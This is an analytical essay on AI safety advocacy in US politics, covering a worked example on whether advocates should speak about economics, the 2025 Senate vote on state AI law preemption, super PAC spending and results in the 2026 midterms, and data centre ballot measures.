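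Earlier in the same exchange, the essay's author had argued that the left has a "fundamentally different focus" from the AI safety movement, which worries about something that might end the world. Much of the left, in the author's view, worries about deepfakes and similar harms that are nasty but not world-ending. Writing before the midterms, the author also thought Republican support was essential because Republicans would hold power until at least 2028, even if the elections changed the balance a little.

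This reasonably answers the commenter's other suggestion, that the safety movement should ally itself with the left, but it doesn't answer the objection about power. If nobody could ever remove the few people who controlled the AI systems, almost all of humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, which is half of the usual definition of existential risk. The essay lists avoiding humanity's full disempowerment among its central aims, so it can't easily treat the subject as a side interest, though a defender could say that dictatorship is not extinction and that life under it might be tolerable.

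The commenter's conclusion also goes too far because caring about concentrated power doesn't require a move to the left. Conservatives have long feared unaccountable government power. The remedies needn't be partisan either. The power concentration guide's more promising ideas include audits to detect hidden loyalties and better security inside AI companies, which an advocate could recommend without mentioning taxes. One reader complained that the guide had left out the best stopgap, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to use it well, which many people who fear a takeover already want.

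So the objection shows that concentrated power is part of the subject, but each economic policy still needs its own argument. The guide estimates that only a few dozen people work on the problem, and it advises most others to keep it in mind without working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from a sudden takeover and a 5% chance of catastrophe from structural failure (gradual disempowerment and similar processes). Congress could pass a law against each danger that would halve its risk. The takeover law would remove 5 percentage points of risk and the structural law 2.5.

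Suppose, using made-up numbers, that if advocates stay silent on economics, the takeover law has a 50% chance of passing and the structural law has a 5% chance. If they speak, they lose some Republican support for the takeover law and its chance of passing falls to 40%, but the structural law's chance rises to 20%.

| Policy | Expected gain from the takeover law | Expected gain from the structural law | Total |
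|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50% × 5 = 2.5 points | 5% × 2.5 = 0.125 points | 2.625 points |
| Speaking | 40% × 5 = 2 points | 20% × 2.5 = 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

Silence wins by an eighth of a point, which is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the inputs. To see what would reverse the result, call the takeover risk *T* and the structural risk *S*. Speaking costs the takeover law 10 points of probability and gains the structural law 15, so speaking is better when

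0.15 × *S*/2 > 0.10 × *T*/2

This simplifies to *S* being more than two-thirds of *T*. If takeover risk is 10%, the condition holds when structural risk exceeds about 6.7%.

Estimates from people who work on these questions fall on both sides of that line. The sceptic guesses that extreme power concentration and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite alignment being solved. If takeover risk is 10%, the risk of all humans losing power this way would be about 1%, and staying silent would clearly be better. If extreme power concentration also counts as structural, the same guess implies a total of roughly 11%, and speaking would be better, provided the law would prevent such concentration. Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of 50% for gradual loss of control is far above the line.

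The political estimates matter just as much. If speaking about economics lowered the takeover law's chances by 5 percentage points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 3.3%. If speaking raised the structural law's chances only from 5% to 10%, the threshold would rise to 20%. Two advocates could agree completely about AI and still disagree about whether to stay silent on economics, because one of them thinks Congress would never pass an automation tax.

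### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every advocate does the same thing. But one organisation could campaign on extinction and say nothing about economics while another campaigned for the tax. If politicians treated them as separate, the takeover law might keep its 50% chance and the structural law might reach 20%. Together they would remove 3 points of risk, more than either policy in the table.

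Politicians may not distinguish between the two groups, and distrust of one could spread to the other, as some of it did from *Nature* to American scientists generally. In the example, dividing the work is still better than everyone staying silent as long as the takeover law's chances stay above 42.5%, so the tax campaigners could do up to three-quarters of the damage that everyone speaking would do. This assumes that one group could win as much support for the structural law as the whole movement could.

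Shared donors and staff would make the separation less convincing. An opponent who found the same foundation behind both groups could fairly ask whether the silent one was neutral. It would help if the groups had different funders and each stated honestly what it worked on, without pretending the other's subject was unimportant.

The example also treats the two dangers as independent. A licensing law could reduce takeover risk while giving a few companies more power, so its benefit might be less than 5 points. A structural law that slowed the race between companies could reduce both risks. And the example assumes that advocates who speak about economics support a law that works. If they backed a badly designed tax that made the government dependent on AI profits, they could lose Republican votes and increase the structural risk.

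## The case for open political alliances, and the 2026 elections

By the 2026 midterms, parts of the AI safety community had given up on staying out of partisan politics and were raising money to elect some candidates and defeat others, though they disagreed about which allies they needed. Much of this activity grew out of a 2025 fight over state AI laws. An unusually mixed alliance won that fight, mainly by campaigning on issues other than extinction.

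### The vote against a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans included a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Technology companies had used their influence in the Trump administration to promote the clause, according to a Politico investigation relayed by ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

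The opponents had little else in common. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, wanted to protect children online and save her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power over their states' laws. Leicht describes the alliance that leading AI safety groups joined as a mix of child safety campaigners, trade unions and populists. It included both regulars at Democratic conventions and people whose politics would suit the right-wing site Breitbart.

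Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, who explained the vote by saying that people want AI but also want protection from abuse. When the proposed ban came back, Republicans were openly split over it. Members of Trump's populist wing worried about lost jobs and about chatbots making lonely men lonelier.

People who favor abstention would stay out of several of these subjects, yet almost every Republican senator voted the way the safety groups wanted. The margin exaggerates how much they agreed, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

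It also helped that the opponents only had to agree on opposing one clause. Leicht doubts that the alliance could easily move on to writing a law, because most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow federal safety rules. A year later, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that offered roughly that exchange, and unions and safety groups both opposed it.

In August 2025, the industry's supporters responded to their defeat by launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to ynet, it is copying the cryptocurrency industry, which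 had spent heavily against hostile politicians to frighten other politicians.

### Supporting candidates in both parties

Public First is the largest network on the other side. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics. Public First follows the transpartisan strategy, so it has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

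Public First agrees with those who favor abstention that lasting rules need support from both parties, but thinks advocates have to spend money on elections to get it. Suppose a Republican congressman wants to back a bill on frontier AI but expects Leading the Future to run advertisements against him in his next primary. A Washington advocate's assurance that her group is neutral won't help him keep his seat, whereas Public First can buy advertisements defending him.

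Some people on the right see this kind of outreach as a disguise. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile polemic, calls another group, Humans First, a front for left-wing effective altruists. Humans First recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's programme as a co-founder and got Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign its founding document. The article's evidence is weak, since a sincere bipartisan campaign would also recruit conservatives. But such attacks are easier to make when the money comes from effective altruists, or from a company that Trump has called "Radical Left". A Republican who accepts Public First's help may have to explain to his voters why Anthropic donated to the group.

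### Joining labour and the populist left

On 14 November 2026, eleven days after the election, an adviser to Guardrails Alliance urged the AI safety community to ally itself with labour and the populist left. Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that launched in June to oppose industry groups such as Leading the Future. Gage reports that its money comes from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and university professors. She places it among the "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. They are trying to tie the issue to one party, which is what staying out of partisan politics is meant to prevent.

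Unions have members in every congressional district, and the threat to their jobs gives those members a reason to worry about AI long before anyone loses control of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a response to a violent attack that AI safety insiders condemned, suggests that the community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. Protests with hedged demands, such as asking companies to promise a pause if everyone else pauses, attract few people. A campaign about jobs could attract many more, and advocates who fear gradual disempowerment already see job loss as part of the risk.

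A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration. This is a serious problem for any advocate who wants federal action while Trump is president. The reader thought that both extinction and permanent dependence on government payments could alarm the populist right, if campaigners used its language and didn't present AI as one more left-wing cause.

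Allies might also stop helping once they had what they wanted. A teachers' union could win limits on AI in classrooms and a contract that protects its members' jobs, and then have no particular reason to spend money on a treaty about superintelligence. The advocate would still be associated with a political party after losing the union's support.

### Can a popular cause survive a partisan champion?

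The dispute over allies depends partly on how much a party label harms an issue. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post of 30 November, garrison (2026) argues that it does little harm to an issue as popular as regulating AI companies. On this view, taking up a popular issue improves a politician's image without damaging the issue's.

Most of garrison's examples involve presidents. Donald Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis while Democrats were attacking him fiercely over both, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want to loosen border policy. When Bernie Sanders came out against the surveillance camera company Flock, many right-wing social media users replied that they disliked him but agreed.

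According to the post, Trump may be the only person who could bring about a freeze on frontier development by himself, and he will resist anything he thinks might hurt the stock market. garrison therefore wants to make the issue as salient as possible, and many of the people with the biggest audiences are partisans. garrison also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, and expects most groups to accept money from a donor who funds the other side too, except perhaps a donor as well known for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch.

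These examples mostly show presidents abandoning or defending their own policies, which is different from getting a president to impose new limits on a rich industry. Gun control is a closer comparison. In 2013 roughly nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, and Democrats championed a bill to require them. Only four Republican senators voted for it, and it failed. As garrison would predict, Democratic support hadn't made background checks unpopular with Republican voters, but those voters' support wasn't enough to win over most Republican senators.

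Garrison may be right about voters and still underestimate the damage in Congress. In experiments on party cues, a leader's opposition often outweighed a good argument, which fits this reading. A senator also has to consider donors, primary voters and the president, who may all care more about the label than the average Republican does.

### More funders, or a different message

Leicht worries more that everyone in the community will choose the same allies than about which allies they choose. Many employees of frontier AI companies will become very rich when those companies go public, and some will want to spend the money on politics. Only a handful of safety groups are ready to receive it. If all the money went to them, opponents would have a very visible target, and the whole movement would depend on one set of tactics.

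It would also exclude some useful politicians. Leicht imagines one who cares deeply about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the main safety groups about jobs, privacy or copyright. At present, such a politician might expect an attack ad for proposing an unusual compromise. With a wider range of groups, at least one would probably be willing to support the proposal, and donors could find one that shared their views.

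However, additional groups wouldn't necessarily look independent. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, critics emphasised the links among a few donors and the people who shared his posts. Ten new organisations funded by Anthropic employees would give those critics more links to cite. Groups with different demands might also undercut each other, because a lawmaker could endorse the mildest proposal and claim that AI safety advocates supported it.

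The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would change the message instead. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that these warnings make good safety policy harder to achieve. They would build a broad coalition around resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from disasters such as pandemics and large cyberattacks. They see AI as amplifying these dangers, so a conservative who finds the idea of superintelligence absurd could still support better preparation.

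Their main example is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Insurers have a similar problem with cyberattacks, because the worst losses could exceed what the market can cover.

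These examples also suggest why the plan might fail. Nobody had to believe in superintelligence to support pandemic preparation, but governments still didn't pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before one, and a campaign for resilience would face the same problem. They also note that the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents drew far less coverage than Coxon's warning of extinction.

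Someone who expects a sudden takeover has a more basic objection. Stronger hospitals and power grids help people recover from a disaster, but people could not recover from permanently losing control to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that forecast, so they disagree with the existential risk community about AI itself as well as about tactics.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs that favour regulation spent $44.4 million in the midterms and industry groups spent $27.9 million, according to Gage, who used Transformer's campaign finance tracker. The figures cover independent expenditures, which groups make for or against candidates without coordinating with them. They are provisional because they run only to 6 November, and the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

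Other totals are higher. By its own count, Public First alone spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. These totals probably include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as spending on state elections. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements in the Florida governor's race.

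Counts of congressional spending also differ. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* cites a TechCrunch figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED estimate of about $10 million more for the general election. Together, these amounts are a third more than the tracker's total for the whole industry side.

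The pro-regulation side is ahead on both main comparisons, by $16.5 million on the tracker's figures and by roughly $9 million on the two big networks' totals. Neither side was among the largest spenders in the election, in which Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that his defeat would teach other politicians that standing up to AI companies ends careers. It also complained that Leading the Future never mentioned his support for AI safety in its advertisements because its own position was so unpopular.

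Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and pro-regulation groups together spent $19 million, according to ynet, or over two-fifths of their reported total for the midterms. He still lost in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rebuked the two AI companies he blamed for the $27 million fight (Rogelberg, 2026).

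For a while, other politicians may have drawn the lesson the forum post predicted. Leicht observed that heavy spending by the industry had led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. But the victory also cost the winners funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, and in October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

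The networks' results in the general election look very different from one another, partly because they chose such different races:

| Group | Approach | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Support candidates in both parties | 41 of 48 won, with two races uncalled | Mostly safe seats; it lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election |
| Public First | Support candidates in both parties | 10 of 17 won | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
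| Tomorrow Together | Attack Republicans | All six targets lost | Democrats did well almost everywhere |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attack candidates with industry support | All five targets lost | Four of the five were Republicans |

Candidates who won with Public First's support include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who were behind two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Four Republicans it backed lost, two in Texas, one in Alabama and one in Florida, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

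Tomorrow Together is the other populist group in Gage's guide, and a former aide to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead it. In late October it spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

Spending money on candidates didn't always secure their agreement or their election. Byron Donalds won the Florida governor's race with Leading the Future's help and then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that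 Trump had carried by 18 points.

### Counting the data centre votes

Voters also decided local ballot measures on data centres, and nearly all went against the industry. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which produced new limits or requirements. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 restrictions and one exception, using research by a consulting firm.

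The counts probably differ because they include different kinds of measures. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker behind the higher count, includes advisory questions, referendums on individual sites and votes on agreements with developers. Ohio seems to account for some of the gap, since Gage, who uses the lower count, lists almost 20 measures there and FOX 2 Detroit lists 21.

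In *Election results 2026*, Chen (2026) cites a still higher figure from the election site Ballotpedia, 46 of 47, which covers all of 2026. The single exception is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, so the choice of count barely changes the result.

The restrictions were often milder than the headlines suggested. According to the full headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), all ten states voted for bans, but the article itself identifies six or more localities that specifically banned construction. Many measures applied only to large projects, typically those using more than 25 megawatts of electricity, or imposed a temporary pause, according to National Law Review. One of the stricter measures, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

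Most voters' reasons had little to do with AI safety. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). A professor who studied opinion in Ohio found that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, but it makes for an unreliable alliance on existential risk. National Law Review suggests that developers may do better if they fund their own infrastructure or generate power on site. A resident who objects to a higher electricity bill might accept that offer, even though the data centre could still train the same model. Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that Google announced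 a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

### A Democratic wave and an unclear mandate

Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so the congressional results are weak evidence for ranking the populists' strategy first, Public First's second and the industry's last. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate seats in five states that Trump had carried by double digits in 2024, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. In such a year, a group that attacks Republicans will look more effective than one that supports some of them.

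The populists' perfect record is also slightly smaller than Gage's count of eleven defeated targets. Husted appears on both groups' lists, so there were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without any AI money, and their races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be about 39%. A national wave makes that outcome more likely because it affects every race at once.

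The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent money opposing him and $300,000 supporting her. A Democratic wave can't easily explain a Democrat's defeat. But one race is very little evidence, and voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

Florida's 25th district shows how much party could matter. Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so the wave helped the industry's candidate there against the safety movement's. To find out whether the spending worked, you'd need to compare the swing in targeted districts with the swing in similar districts that nobody targeted.

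Even that comparison would miss most of the contest, because most of the money went to primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that as late as October the two biggest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

Polls can make AI look like a major or a negligible priority for voters, depending on the question. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% named AI as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The two results are compatible, because voters could rate several issues as important in the first poll but had to choose one in the second. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing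 AI Regulation*, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear and point out that more voters cited government corruption and the cost of living.

This is a problem for Garrison's argument, which applies to issues that are both popular and salient. AI regulation is popular, but a politician who opposes it may lose few votes if hardly anyone votes mainly on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a Gallup question that asks people to name the country's most important problem. About half of one percent say AI or technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those people probably have something mundane in mind, such as a nearby data centre.

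*Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, cites Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, who found that Democratic candidates for governor did worse if they supported data centre bans. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the candidates who called for bans may have been running in states that were harder for Democrats to win. Gina Hinojosa, who called for a ban, won in Texas.

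The extinction warning reached voters, but usually alongside other complaints. ynet attributes the pro-regulation side's success to translating the fear of extinction into everyday problems such as lost jobs, children's safety and noisy data centres. After winning his Senate race in Georgia, the Democrat Jon Ossoff attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers and warn that their own products could wipe out humanity. His attack put extinction before a very large audience, but as part of a grievance against the rich, the association that the abstention stance tries to avoid.

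### What Democratic control has changed so far

The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so Democrats have not yet used their majorities to pass or block anything. So far they have mostly changed how they talk. According to ynet, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey has joked that technology executives will need to plant forests for all the subpoenas.

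So AI is becoming more associated with Democrats, but specifically with their message about bills, billionaires and Trump's friends in the industry. It is harder to tell whether the public now sees AI policy in general as a Democratic issue. In July, before most of these advertisements ran, half of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Cato Institute notes that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres important were more likely to vote Democratic. That may be an early sign that AI is becoming a partisan issue, or unhappy voters may just have named more problems.

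Republicans have not united against AI safety in response, and some of the party's strategists fault its messaging on AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes calls that messaging very unpopular and says that promising to beat China did not resonate where it needed to. Another strategist says Republicans have done a bad job of explaining how their policies would help ordinary people. Neither describes a Republican in Congress who has changed position on catastrophic risk, and a party that thinks its problem is messaging may change its messaging and keep its position.

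In the House, members of both parties have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but Obernolte has not accepted Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act. Leading the Future's spokesman says AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate and has urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. His advice is self-interested, because his group benefits when bills stall, but he is right about the votes. When the bill returns in January, the number of Republican sponsors will be an early measure of how much support it gained or lost because of the election.
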